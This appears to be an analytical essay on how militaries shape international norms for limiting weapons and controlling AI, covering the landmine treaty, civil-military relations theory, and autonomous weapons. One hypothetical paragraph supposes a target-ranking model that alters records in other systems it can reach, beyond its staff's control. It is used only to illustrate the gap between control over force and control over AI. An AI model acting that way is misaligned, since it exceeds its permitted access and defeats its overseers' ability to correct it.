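# How armed forces shape international norms for controlling advanced AI systems

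## Who speaks for the military, and what human control means

Armed forces help make most of the international rules that limit weapons. Officers advise their governments on the drawbacks of a proposed limit, sit beside diplomats during negotiations, train troops to follow the resulting rules, and sometimes persuade political leaders to reject the limit. Armed forces also buy artificial intelligence. They build it into autonomous weapons, which can find and strike targets without further instruction, and use it to search intelligence and suggest what to attack. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years. A newer question is whether people can keep control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

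Two terms cause confusion in these debates. "The military" can mean a general or a defence minister, who may want different things from the same treaty. "Control" can mean that a person approves every shot a weapon fires, or that people have real command of the software behind it.

### How a norm forms and hardens

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, written or unwritten. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define it as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and stress obligation. States that break a norm meet disapproval and usually feel a need to explain themselves, so their explanations can reveal a norm even where some states ignore it. In the 1990s, for example, US officials kept explaining why American forces still needed landmines in South Korea, which they would have had no need to do without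 a norm against mines.

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments to adopt the norm. Their example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Soldiers were a large part of his audience, and he and his colleagues had to talk commanders out of treating captured medical staff as spoils of war and convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. If enough states adopt the norm, a cascade follows, in which other governments imitate the early adopters because of pressure to conform, a wish for legitimacy or their leaders' self-esteem. The last stage, which many norms never reach, is internalization, when hardly anyone argues about the norm any more.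 For example, few people now ask whether medics should have immunity in war.

As Finnemore and Sikkink read the evidence, a norm rarely passes from emergence to cascade before about a third of all states have accepted it. Some 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had accepted the Ottawa mine treaty that December. They admit that nobody has a theory of why the tipping point falls where it does, so the figure is a rough pattern drawn from a few cases. It also matters whether the states that accept include critical states, those whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. France and Britain both made landmines, so their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 probably counted for more than the support of a country that had none. The cascade went ahead even though the United States stayed out. For most weapons, the critical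 states will be those whose armed forces have the weapon or want it, which is one reason the opinions of officers in a few countries can matter so much.

Norms tend to become stricter in stages. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, traces the ban on mines through half a century of weaker agreements. On mines, the 1949 Geneva Conventions addressed only who should clear them after a war. The 1977 protocols to those conventions did not regulate specific conventional weapons. A 1980 agreement restricted mines without prohibiting them, and many observers thought it a failure, but campaigners and sympathetic governments built on it until they secured the 1997 ban. Most bans have also come after a weapon had already caused harm. The main exception is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone had used such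 lasers in war.

### Treaties, declarations and policies

A treaty legally binds the states that join it. Negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it under its own constitution, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A government can drop out at any of these steps. It may even allow a text to pass and later attach a reservation or stay outside the treaty (Ebo and Prizeman, *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, 2026).

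A political declaration is a public promise without legal force. The United States launched one on the military use of AI in 2023. Governments that join it promise, among other things, that senior officials will oversee the development and deployment of military AI. A national policy is an instruction that a government gives only to its own forces and can rewrite without asking anyone abroad. The best-known example in this field is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that states also develop unspoken understandings of what is appropriate, and that these grow out of how militaries design and use their equipment.

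The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It is also the forum where states discuss autonomous weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal by formally objecting.

Consensus is looser than unanimity, because a government with doubts can let a text through and record its reservations, but it is still very useful to anyone who wants delay. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) describes how a few countries kept that year's CCW review conference from making progress on either incendiary or autonomous weapons. Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) reports that three years later Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only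 if the meeting restricted the participation of observers, so delegates met informally.

The latest review conference closed in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers kept the 128 parties from authorizing treaty negotiations. Delegates instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, which is about half the world's states and well above Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third mark. The count does not refute Finnemore and Sikkink, because being open to talks is less than accepting a norm, and it fits their point that some states matter far more than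 others. There may also be more objectors than the states that objected openly, since Ebo and Prizeman observe that governments can hide behind the one delegation that breaks consensus.

### Officers and ministries

The uniformed services are the serving officers and their staffs, such as the US Joint Chiefs of Staff or the Russian General Staff. The defence ministry is the department that runs the armed forces under a political head, normally a civilian in a democracy. In the United States, it is the Pentagon. Journalists often call both "the military", and the two are easier to confuse in the United States because the Joint Chiefs work inside the Pentagon.

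Donald Rumsfeld, the civilian defence secretary, set out to transform the US forces in the early 2000s against resistance from many of their officers. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) cites political scientist Risa Brooks's finding that Rumsfeld's side was clearly dominant in planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion. His close oversight secured compliance, but it also cut short the exchange between civilians and officers and narrowed the range of advice that reached top decision-makers.

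Delegates to arms talks in Geneva speak for their governments, so when the United States or Russia opposes a treaty mandate, that alone is not evidence of what its generals advised. The generals may have demanded the position, gone along with it, or argued against it in private.

### Where armed forces enter

Officers usually start advising political leaders long before any negotiation. Leaders need to know what a weapon does, what could replace it and whether an adversary could cheat undetected, and officers hold much of that knowledge. *Agency Theory*, a paper on civil–military relations in Africa, compares the civilian to a car owner who must rely on the mechanic to say which repairs are necessary. The historian Richard Kohn, whom Blankshain quotes, thinks officers can get round civilian authority without breaking any law, by framing the options, tailoring their advice or predicting nasty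 consequences.

Officers can also join the delegation itself as advisers or technical experts, roles that differ little from a negotiator's. UN groups of governmental experts formally advise the Secretary-General, but Ebo and Prizeman report that they have increasingly worked as negotiating forums, and that in some cases a single expert's objection prevented agreement on a substantive report. Whoever briefs such an expert therefore has considerable influence.

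After a treaty is signed, the debate over it moves to domestic politics. In the United States, senators can call the service chiefs to testify, and a senator who doubts the treaty will listen closely for hesitation. The officers answer to both the president and Congress. Blankshain cites Owens's view that when the two disagree, the military tends to side with the branch that favours its own views, though never to the point of disobeying the president's direct orders. Kohn adds that officers can leak information, get retired generals to speak for them, or go to friends in Congress.

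Militaries also shape norms, less visibly, through weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty covers weapons that a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts, and the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* notes that some states outside the protocol also have review procedures. Military lawyers do much of this work. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* describes best practice as starting reviews as early as possible and giving those lawyers technical training in the systems they review. AI makes the task harder to define. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) examines who must review an AI weapon and what exactly they must review. The second question is difficult when the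 maker can alter the software after delivery.

Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should fight, turns a rule into training and orders, or leaves it on paper.

Battlefield practice can shape norms without diplomatic negotiation. Bode's main example is air defence. From the 1960s, militaries worried that human crews could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so designers automated more and more of the work. The US Phalanx and comparable Russian and French naval systems can track and target fully automatically, and 89 states now operate air defence systems of some kind. Although nobody designed these weapons to settle how much human control is enough, Bode argues that over decades they set a low standard for it.

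### Three accounts of the officer's motives

Civil–military relations is the study of how a society, its government and its armed forces deal with one another. Its central problem, as the political scientist Peter Feaver puts it, is how to have a military "strong enough to do anything the civilians ask them to" yet obedient enough to do only what they authorize. Civilian control is the principle that political leaders make the final decisions. The main theories of civilian control are about defence policy in general, so anything they imply for an officer asked to give up a weapon is an inference.

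Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), described the officer as a professional with expertise in the management of violence and a duty to protect society. Under what he called objective control, civilians leave officers wide freedom in operations and tactics, and officers in return keep out of politics. Huntington held that military leaders should represent the needs of military security within government, advise on the options, and carry out the government's decision even when it "runs violently counter" to their own judgement. Such an officer, asked to accept a limit on a weapon, would explain the military disadvantages, perhaps bluntly, and comply once the civilians had decided. He would be most likely to object to a limit that governs tactics, such as a rule fixing how an operator must approve each shot, because he regards tactics as his own responsibility.

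Morris Janowitz, a sociologist, answered in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that soldiers could not stand so far apart from the rest of society. He thought the line between war and peace was fading and armies were becoming "constabulary forces" whose officers needed political awareness and would have to absorb many of their society's values. On this view, officers' attitudes to a weapon should roughly follow the public's. They will need little persuading to give up a weapon the public finds repugnant, but they will probably resist giving up one the public sees as a way to bring its own soldiers home alive, and will do so with public support.

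In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver set aside professional identity and borrowed a model from economics. Civilians are principals, officers are their agents, and the agents know more about their own activities than the principals do. Officers are "working" when they diligently do what civilians want and "shirking" when they pursue something else, however energetically. *Agency Theory* explains that, in this model, officers care about honour, about policies that do not risk their lives needlessly and that give them overwhelming superiority in battle, and about being left alone. Whether they shirk depends on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', how likely they are to get caught, and whether they would be punished. So officers will readily accept a limit on a weapon if it was of little use, or if civilians offer something in return, such as less intrusive supervision. If the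 weapon promises superiority and compliance is hard to check, Feaver's model suggests that officers will give inflated estimates of the threat and implement the limit slowly or grudgingly.

Open disagreement is not shirking in this sense. Feaver wants officers to advise strenuously against decisions they think foolish and then to carry them out, because "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong". But honest pessimism about a treaty and calculated exaggeration can sound the same in a hearing. To tell them apart, civilians can order audits and reports, which Feaver calls police patrols, or rely on "fire alarms", meaning outsiders such as journalists, think tanks and rival services who speak up when something looks wrong. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* says that the more burdensome monitoring is, the less intrusive it is likely to be. Monitoring secret weapons and complicated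 software would probably be very burdensome.

Punishment for insubordination is also uncertain. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two cases they regard as plain insubordination. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur over his conduct in the Korean War, but General Colin Powell served out his term after helping to defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

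Each account has a weakness. *Agency Theory* raises the charge that Huntington's argument is circular because he explains civilian control by professionalism and then defines a professional officer as one who submits to civilians. Janowitz offers less on how civilians control officers from day to day. Feaver limits his claims to countries where the armed forces already accept that civilians may punish them. *Agency Theory* argues that the model is also useful in fragile democracies, but a pattern found in Washington may not hold for the Russian General Staff. All three treat officers much alike, whereas the political scientist Jeffrey Legro focuses on each service's beliefs about how wars should be fought.

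### Two meanings of human control

Human control over force means that people decide whether to attack, or can effectively supervise that decision. A naval officer exercises this control when authorizing a missile launch against an approaching aircraft. Human control over an AI system means that people can understand the system, correct it and shut it down, whatever its use. An engineer exercises this control when they notice that a model is producing faulty supply forecasts, take it offline and repair it.

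Diplomatic debate about human control has dealt almost entirely with the use of force. The ICRC and many states ask for "meaningful human control", while US policy sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each attack. The teaching unit *Autonomy in weapons systems* points out that designers must build control into a weapon, that commanders must preserve it in use, and that the right amount varies. A gun that shoots down incoming shells can run by itself within limits of time and place, but choosing targets in a cluttered area at unpredictable times requires much more human judgement.

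Outsiders often cannot tell how much control humans had over an attack. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that hovers and then dives on its target, to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs every mission. Bode notes that the company had earlier advertised an autonomous mode.

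A military can keep human control over the use of force while lacking control over the AI it uses. Suppose a headquarters uses a general-purpose model to rank possible targets. Officers check every suggestion against drone footage and reports that the model has never touched, take as long as they need, and reject many of the suggestions. They control the use of force, and the arrangement would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every attack. But no one at the headquarters can explain why the model ranks targets as it does, and only the supplier can change it. If the model began altering records in other systems it had access to, the staff would have no dependable way to stop it.

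In practice, poor understanding of the machine also impairs the decision to fire. Bode found that air defence crews often have only seconds to authorize an attack, after long stretches with little to do, and that the system's complexity keeps them from understanding how it works. She counts these difficulties among the factors in air defence failures where a person was in the loop or supervising it but control was still poor. Her cases include the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020 and two friendly fire incidents in Iraq in 2003.

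Bode suggests that the confusion arises partly because states have never made clear what the human is there to do. Some want a person who can answer for the attack, or whose involvement respects the dignity of the people under fire. Those are reasons for control over force. Others want someone to correct the system's errors or act as a fail-safe in an emergency, which comes close to control over the AI system. A military can also have control over a system without controlling each use of force. The Harpy, an older munition that loiters in the air and attacks radars, can strike using its sensors, without human intervention. Its engineers may understand it perfectly well, and its crew can decline to launch it, but after launch nobody has to approve the particular radar it hits.

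## The view that armed forces obstruct limits on weapons they want

Honest, obedient officers can still be bad judges of a weapons treaty if their service has come to need the weapon. The political scientists Jack Snyder, Barry Posen and Scott Sagan supplied much of the theory behind this view. Snyder and Posen mainly wanted to explain the war plans of European armies, and Sagan the dangers of nuclear weapons spreading to new states, so applying their work to arms control extends it. The extension is small, because a treaty threatens most of what they thought a service tries to protect.

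### What a service protects

By 1914 the European military powers had adopted plans to attack, although considerable evidence suggested that defenders would have the advantage. In *Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder argues that planners let their organizations' interest in autonomy, prestige, growth and wealth override their calculations. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen examines France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and also concludes that militaries prefer the offensive.

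*Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive* (Carter, 1998), by a US Air Force major, brings together the reasons armed forces prefer offence. Attackers choose the time and place, so their staffs can plan in detail. Planners could work out the first 72 hours of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq long before it began, whereas a defender mostly has to react. An attack also needs forces that are trained, equipped and in position, which justifies a larger standing organization, while a defender can rely on obstacles and call up reserves. Posen also argued that offensive plans win a service more independence from civilians, and that defence turns "specialists in victory" into "specialists in attrition", a less attractive role.

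Sagan makes a narrower claim about officers in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He accepts that they may be no keener than civilians to use force in general, but he expects them to favour preventive war more, because they are trained to see victory as defeating the enemy and to leave the diplomatic, moral and domestic consequences to others. The benefits of an arms treaty are mostly of these kinds. It may reassure a neighbour, spare civilians after the fighting stops, or keep a third country from acquiring the weapon. Officers can more easily see how the treaty limits their own service's plans.

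*Civil-Military Relations and Nuclear Weapons* notes that scholars still disagree about whether officers are more warlike than civilians. The argument that armed forces obstruct weapons limits does not depend on the answer, because it assumes only that officers want to keep their options open and dislike outsiders deciding which weapons they may have.

### How a preference becomes a blocked rule

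Long before any diplomat proposes limiting a weapon, a service has taken it up, written it into its manuals, trained people to use it and asked for money to replace it when it wears out. By the 1990s US forces had been doing this with landmines for half a century, and *Not Without Risk*, a Naval War College paper, describes mines as part of the tactics and procedures that the services taught. Giving up such a weapon means rewriting plans that people have spent careers learning.

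Officers then find it easier to defend the weapon because they know more about it than civilians do. Feaver's model also rests on this advantage. Stephen Van Evera, whose research Carter summarizes, argued that militaries can exaggerate threats by combining worst-case estimates of the enemy with cautious estimates of their own strength. They can do this honestly, since a commander who underrates the enemy may lose a battle, while overrating the enemy mostly wastes money. Secrecy makes the estimates harder to check. During the Cold War, for example, the US Strategic Air Command gave civilians as little access as it could to the plan for nuclear war.

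An armed service that opposes a limit on weapons also finds allies among manufacturers, who want sales, and among some legislators, who trust generals more than diplomats. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service found allies when it lobbied against the 1925 ban on gas. Erickson reports in *Changing History?* that during the talks on the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, defence companies worried most about their sales and sought a say in the treaty's design.

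The last requirement is a veto point, a place in a procedure where one participant or a small group can stop a proposal. Examples include a Senate vote on ratification and the CCW's consensus rule, which the major military powers used in November 2026. Opponents can defeat a limit by winning at any one veto point. Delay also helps them, because they keep the weapon while negotiations continue.

Erickson, a political scientist, similarly argues that states with the strongest militaries tend to have the most formal power over agendas and votes in international institutions, so they can keep unwelcome proposals from coming up at all. In 1974 seven states, led by Sweden, proposed banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets. Only thirteen states had backed the ban by 1976, while the United States and Britain played down questions about the weapon's effects, and supporters dropped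 the proposal. Thirty years later, a coalition negotiated a ban outside the CCW, but it defined the weapon narrowly enough to allow more accurate, self-destructing models.

Her evidence concerns governments rather than military officers, and weak states can also use consensus rules to block agreements. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty this way in March 2013. Its supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

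### The Joint Chiefs and the landmine

Anti-personnel mines are a good test because officers argued about them in public. President Clinton announced in May 1996 that the United States would seek a worldwide ban, and in his *Remarks on the Antipersonnel Landmines Initiative* (1996) he thanked the Joint Chiefs for their help with the policy. Under the policy, US forces would give up "dumb" mines, which can stay live for decades, everywhere except Korea. They would keep "smart" mines, which destroy themselves after a set period, until an international ban took effect.

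A year later Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Hagel proposed to end funding for new deployments of any anti-personnel mine from 2000. *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (Kozaryn, 1997) reports that the chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, all the service chiefs and nine regional and functional commanders wrote to the head of the Senate Armed Services Committee that the bill would "unnecessarily endanger U.S. military forces". They argued that mines protect a unit's flanks, shape the battlefield and make other weapons more effective. Twenty-four retired four-star generals also wrote to Clinton to object, citing studies suggesting that casualties might rise by as much as 35 per cent without self-destructing mines. William Cohen, the civilian defence secretary, had sent his own objection two weeks before the chiefs sent theirs.

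Korea was the Pentagon's best argument for keeping land mines. Seoul lies 27 miles from the border, according to Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines*, and a North Korean army of about a million stood on the other side. A Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*, that mines "don't stop troops; all they do is slow them down", which would give the defenders time to bring up other weapons. Pentagon officials added that the American mines were in warehouses near the border and that troops would lay them only if an invasion looked imminent.

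At the treaty talks in Oslo that September, US negotiators asked for an exception for Korea and nine years to phase out the mines. They also wanted to keep anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines from soldiers on foot. The other governments refused. On 17 September Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. He said he would not send soldiers abroad "without doing everything we can to make them as secure as possible" (Garamone, 1997, *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*).

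This case shows much of the mechanism, but not all of it. The administration had preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, the UN forum in Geneva, which after six months had not agreed to put landmines on its agenda. Canada and its allies avoided that veto point by writing the treaty outside the UN, without a consensus rule. A majority of the responsible Senate committee supported the refusal to sign, according to a report in the records of the U.S. Congress. But Congress had earlier passed Leahy's one-year moratorium on using mines, so both sides had allies among legislators. Contrary to what the mechanism predicts, Erickson found that mine producers' support helped the treaty along, because they expected to earn more from clearing mines than from selling such a cheap product.

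The officers' influence on the president is harder to measure. Dan Goure, a defence analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that this was the issue on which the military "truly dug in its heels". In *Influence and Outcome*, Chester (1999), an Army officer, gives much of the credit to the bureaucracy's unity against campaigners, newspapers, allied governments and the Pope. He also notes that Clinton was vulnerable over his lack of military service and faced a wounded war veteran, Robert Dole, in the 1996 election. A president with a stronger record on defence might have suffered less political damage for overruling the same generals.

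### The reply from retired commanders

Fifteen retired commanders had already backed a ban on anti-personnel landmines in an open letter to President Clinton, which filled a page of the New York Times on 3 April 1996. They called a ban "not only humane, but also militarily responsible", because US forces had plenty of other weapons. The signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led US forces in the Gulf War; David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and James Hollingsworth, who had commanded US troops in Korea. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which campaigned for the ban, drafted the letter and paid for the page.

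Human Rights Watch's *In Its Own Words* (1997) supported the retired officers with evidence from a newly obtained fifteen-volume Army study of mine warfare, dating from 1972. In Korea, American minefields killed American soldiers, and the enemy's main source of mines was captured US stock. In Vietnam, the Army estimated that 90 per cent of the mines and booby traps used against its troops were American-made or contained American parts. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said in 1993 that "we kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else".

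These records weaken the general claim that mines save American lives, but they are less directly relevant to the newer, self-destructing mines that the chiefs were defending in 1997. The Vietnam figure combines mines with booby traps, and a trap made from an unexploded American shell is not evidence against American mines. An enemy also gets less use from a captured minefield if the mines destroy themselves within days.

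The commanders had retired and no longer had budgets or plans to protect, which may be why they could speak so freely. The twenty-four generals who wrote in favour of mines had also retired, and one of them, John Vessey, was a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, like Jones. Institutional interest therefore cannot explain why the two men took opposite sides.

### Five countries leave the treaty

Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, had accepted the ban on anti-personnel mines but decided in 2025 to leave it. In March the Polish and Baltic defence ministers jointly recommended withdrawal, arguing that the military threat to NATO's eastern members had grown and that their forces should have flexibility and freedom of choice. Their view of what the forces should have is weak evidence of what the forces had asked for. Estonia's minister, Hanno Pevkur, said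 his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines, and stressed solidarity within the region. Estonia's decision is therefore hard to explain as an attempt by its armed forces to keep a weapon they needed.

Finland's case fits the theory better. In late 2024, after watching how Russia fought in Ukraine, the chief of defence, General Janne Jaakkola, put the question on the agenda by publicly calling for a discussion of bringing mines back. Civilians made the decision, and in April 2025 the government announced its plan to withdraw.

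The organizational argument cannot by itself explain why all five countries left the ban when they did. Armies want autonomy and budgets every year, yet these governments kept the ban for more than a decade and left only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The argument may explain why someone in the military had a proposal ready once the threat had grown.

### Which limits, and whose reasons

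The landmine treaty is evidence that armed forces do not resist every limit. Sigal's *Negotiating Minefields* describes how a few campaigning groups with almost no mass membership got more than a hundred countries to outlaw a weapon that their armies had long used. Erickson thinks the big powers made little effort to stop the groups because mines had low strategic value overall. Even the US forces gave up most of their mines. By September 1997 they had destroyed 1.5 million long-lived ones, and the chiefs said they supported the president's policy of ending reliance on mines once they had a replacement.

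An officer could also support one ban and oppose another. *CWC support continues to grow*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists Vessey, who signed the letter defending mines, among the military leaders who backed the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also lists Jones and Schwarzkopf, who wanted mines banned as well.

Snyder's own theory leaves room for this. As Carter explains it, an organization's bias grows with the threat to its sense of purpose and weakens where the evidence about a weapon is beyond dispute. The theory therefore implies that a service will fight hardest for a weapon that is close to its identity and whose usefulness is uncertain, and will readily give up one that nobody would miss. The preference for the offensive also helps explain which mines the Americans kept. A Marine captain complained in 1954 that mines got in the way of the Marines' "time-honored offensive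 tactics". Self-destructing mines avoid this problem because a commander can use them to stop an attack and later counterattack over the same ground.

This narrower version of the argument is more believable, but it can easily become circular. Someone can claim after the event that a service resisted a limit because it valued the weapon, then cite the resistance as proof that it did. An analyst needs a separate measure of value, such as the weapon's place in war plans before anyone proposed a limit. Budgets would have been a poor measure for landmines, which were cheap but which the chiefs defended fiercely.

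A military objection may not be obstruction if the reason behind it is sound. The North Korean army was a real threat, and on both Huntington's and Feaver's accounts, officers who believed that mines would buy time for Seoul had a duty to tell the president so. But that reason applied only to the Korean border. The chiefs' letter defended self-destructing mines for use in combat generally, and an exception for Korea would probably not have satisfied them. Carter sets a useful standard for calling a military belief dogmatic, which is that the organization must have had the contrary evidence and rejected it. The Army had its own history of mine warfare from 1972, but the chiefs could answer that the newer mines had fixed the worst problems, so the charge of dogmatism is only partly proved.

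The handling of the promised replacement is more damaging. Clinton ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives to the mines by 2003, and by 2006 for Korea. Leklem (1998) reports in *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First* that in May 1998 the administration promised to sign the ban by 2006 if suitable alternatives existed. Kozaryn puts the research budget at $3 million for 1998 and $5 million for 1999. (Her figure of $2 billion for 1997 looks like a misprint for $2 million.) By comparison, the government planned to spend $68 million on clearing other countries' mines in 1998 alone. The Pentagon also ran the search, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reported each year on whether the forces still needed mines, so the military had a large say in whether the condition for giving up a weapon it wanted had been met.

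The United States did not sign the landmine treaty in 2006. *Obama Says No to Landmines* (Groves and Bromund, 2014) quotes General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still calling mines "an important tool" in March 2014. That September, President Obama barred US forces from using them outside Korea. The argument that mines were needed in Korea, if sound, justified staying out of a treaty that allowed no exceptions, but it did not justify keeping mines for use elsewhere.

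## The view that armed forces are natural supporters of restraint

In 1996, retired commanders asked President Clinton to ban landmines, and they argued on military grounds. A broader version of their argument is that officers have professional reasons to want limits on weapons, so diplomats should treat them as allies.

### What a commander wants from a weapon

Officers can object to weapons with unpredictable effects even if they have no particular concern for the enemy. Commanders are responsible for what their weapons do, and before an attack they have to judge whether the target is military and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive for the advantage they expect. If nobody can predict a weapon's effects, commanders can only guess, but they are still blamed for the results. The weapon may also kill their own troops, since an infection that starts in an enemy port can spread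 across the front line.

Mutual limits protect an army's own soldiers too. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, give the example of a bullet that leaves glass splinters in the body, which surgeons struggle to remove because glass does not show up on X-rays. An ordinary bullet would disable a soldier just as well, so an army that gives up glass bullets loses almost nothing, and its own wounded benefit if the enemy also gives them up. The CCW's first protocol bans weapons of this kind. Scharre and Lamberth think that in wartime armies hold back because they fear reprisals, and that international disapproval does little. If they are right, this reason for restraint is weak when the enemy has no comparable weapon.

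Armed forces are also used to legal limits. In a review under Article 36, lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether troops can direct it at a military target and contain its effects. They can approve the weapon, approve it with restrictions, or reject it. The United States never ratified the protocol that contains Article 36, but the Pentagon has required its own reviews since 1974. Officers who have worked under this system should not find a new rule strange, and the lawyers can add it to their checks.

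Starting reviews early matters most with autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody can review such a weapon properly without examining the engineers' choices. If the training data are unrepresentative, the weapon may systematically misidentify targets, and a badly designed screen can overload operators or push them towards one decision. The article also gives commanders a larger role than debates about human control usually do. Commanders can confine a weapon to a marked area, a category of target or a fixed period. These limits may matter more than an operator's last-second chance to abort, because operators, like the air defence crews Bode studied, often cannot keep up with the machine, and they may trust it too much. Commanders do not need to write code to set these limits, but they do need to know how the system is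 likely to fail.

### Rules that soldiers can follow

Soldiers can also help make a rule workable. Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to limit weapons from ancient times to the present, and they think a limit is most likely to last if it draws a clear line and armed forces can comply with it. Officers are well placed to judge whether a proposed limit meets these two conditions.

Submarine warfare shows how a rule can fail when obeying it endangers the forces it binds. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) describes the "cruiser rules" that applied at the start of the First World War. A warship had to stop and search a merchant ship, and make sure the crew were safe, before sinking it. Submarines were vulnerable on the surface, so a captain who obeyed the rules risked his boat. Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning in February 1915. Governments reasserted the rules in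 the London Naval Treaty of 1930, but obeying them still put submarines at risk. In the Second World War, the United States, which had promoted the rules, waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

Submariners could have warned the drafters in 1930 that captains would break the rule. But if submariners had written it themselves, they might have allowed captains to sink ships on sight, and captains would have complied because the rule barely restricted them. Military advice can make a rule easier to obey by fitting it to real conditions or by requiring less, and a government needs someone outside the service to tell it which has happened.

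### A colonel's case for human control

Bell, a US Army colonel, wrote his paper as an Army War College fellow at Duke University. It gives his own views, not the Army's. He begins from the principle that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon remains responsible for it. The commander must still make the usual judgements about targets and civilian harm, and also consider whether a less harmful option would work.

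Bell argues that to make those judgements, people need to understand the surroundings and the system's limits, follow the reasons for its choices, and be able to override it or abort the mission. The system also has to behave predictably, and the chain of command has to make clear who is responsible for it. Several of these requirements go beyond control over force, because a commander who can follow a system's reasoning and overrule it already has much of what is needed to control the AI system itself.

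Bell would make the rules stricter as autonomy increases. He prefers weapons that need a person's explicit authorization for each attack. He would allow other weapons to attack within limits that people set in advance, as long as operators monitor them. He wants a strong presumption against using weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input.

The usual objection is that limits will put the United States at a disadvantage against adversaries that accept none. Bell replies that a race without limits would produce "unpredictable, brittle, and easily spoofed systems", which could themselves become a disadvantage and unintentionally escalate a conflict. He also criticizes Directive 3000.09 for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining human control precisely.

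Even so, Bell does not ask for a ban. When jamming has cut off communications, he would still permit limited autonomous attacks if commanders approve the circumstances beforehand, the weapon stays within set limits of time and place, and it can return to base or deactivate itself. He acknowledges that autonomous weapons appeal most when communications are jammed, so his exception covers the use that armed forces are likely to want most. Bell is one officer, and surveys are a better guide to what officers in general think about AI.

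### How cautious are officers?

The best-known evidence of military caution concerns decisions to go to war. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises*, Betts studied the advice US military and civilian leaders gave on twenty decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate, in crises including Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. Political scientists usually cite him for finding that officers were generally no keener than civilians to intervene, but tended to want more force once the country was committed.

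*Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989) reports something similar for the years after 1973. The military's voice was "neither the most bellicose nor the most commanding" when presidents considered using force, but senior officers had considerable influence over how to use it.

Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, tested the pattern over a much longer period, from 1816 to 1992. They compared the share of veterans in the US executive branch and legislature with the country's record in militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They used veterans because earlier research had found that veterans' opinions were closer to officers' opinions than to those of civilians who had never served. As the share of veterans rose, the United States became less likely to start a dispute. Once a dispute had begun, however,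 the country used more force when the share of veterans was higher.

Feaver and Gelpi's later book, *Choosing Your Battles*, drew largely on surveys from 1998 and 1999. Andrew Bacevich, who reviewed it for the Independent Institute, reports that civilians without military experience were more willing than officers to intervene, especially where no vital national interest was at stake. These civilians were also more willing to limit the force troops could use, while officers preferred to use full force and win quickly.

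This double finding makes military caution a much weaker reason to expect support for weapons treaties than it seems. Such treaties limit how a state fights, which is the kind of limit officers in these studies liked least. A general may advise against a war and then, once it has started, resent any rule that might delay victory. This inference is uncertain because Gelpi and Feaver measured how much force the country used, not which weapons it used, and an army can use overwhelming force without breaking any treaty. Officers could also, consistent with these findings, support rules that make accidental war less likely, such as a rule that software may never begin an attack on another country by itself, because such rules would appeal to their caution about starting wars.

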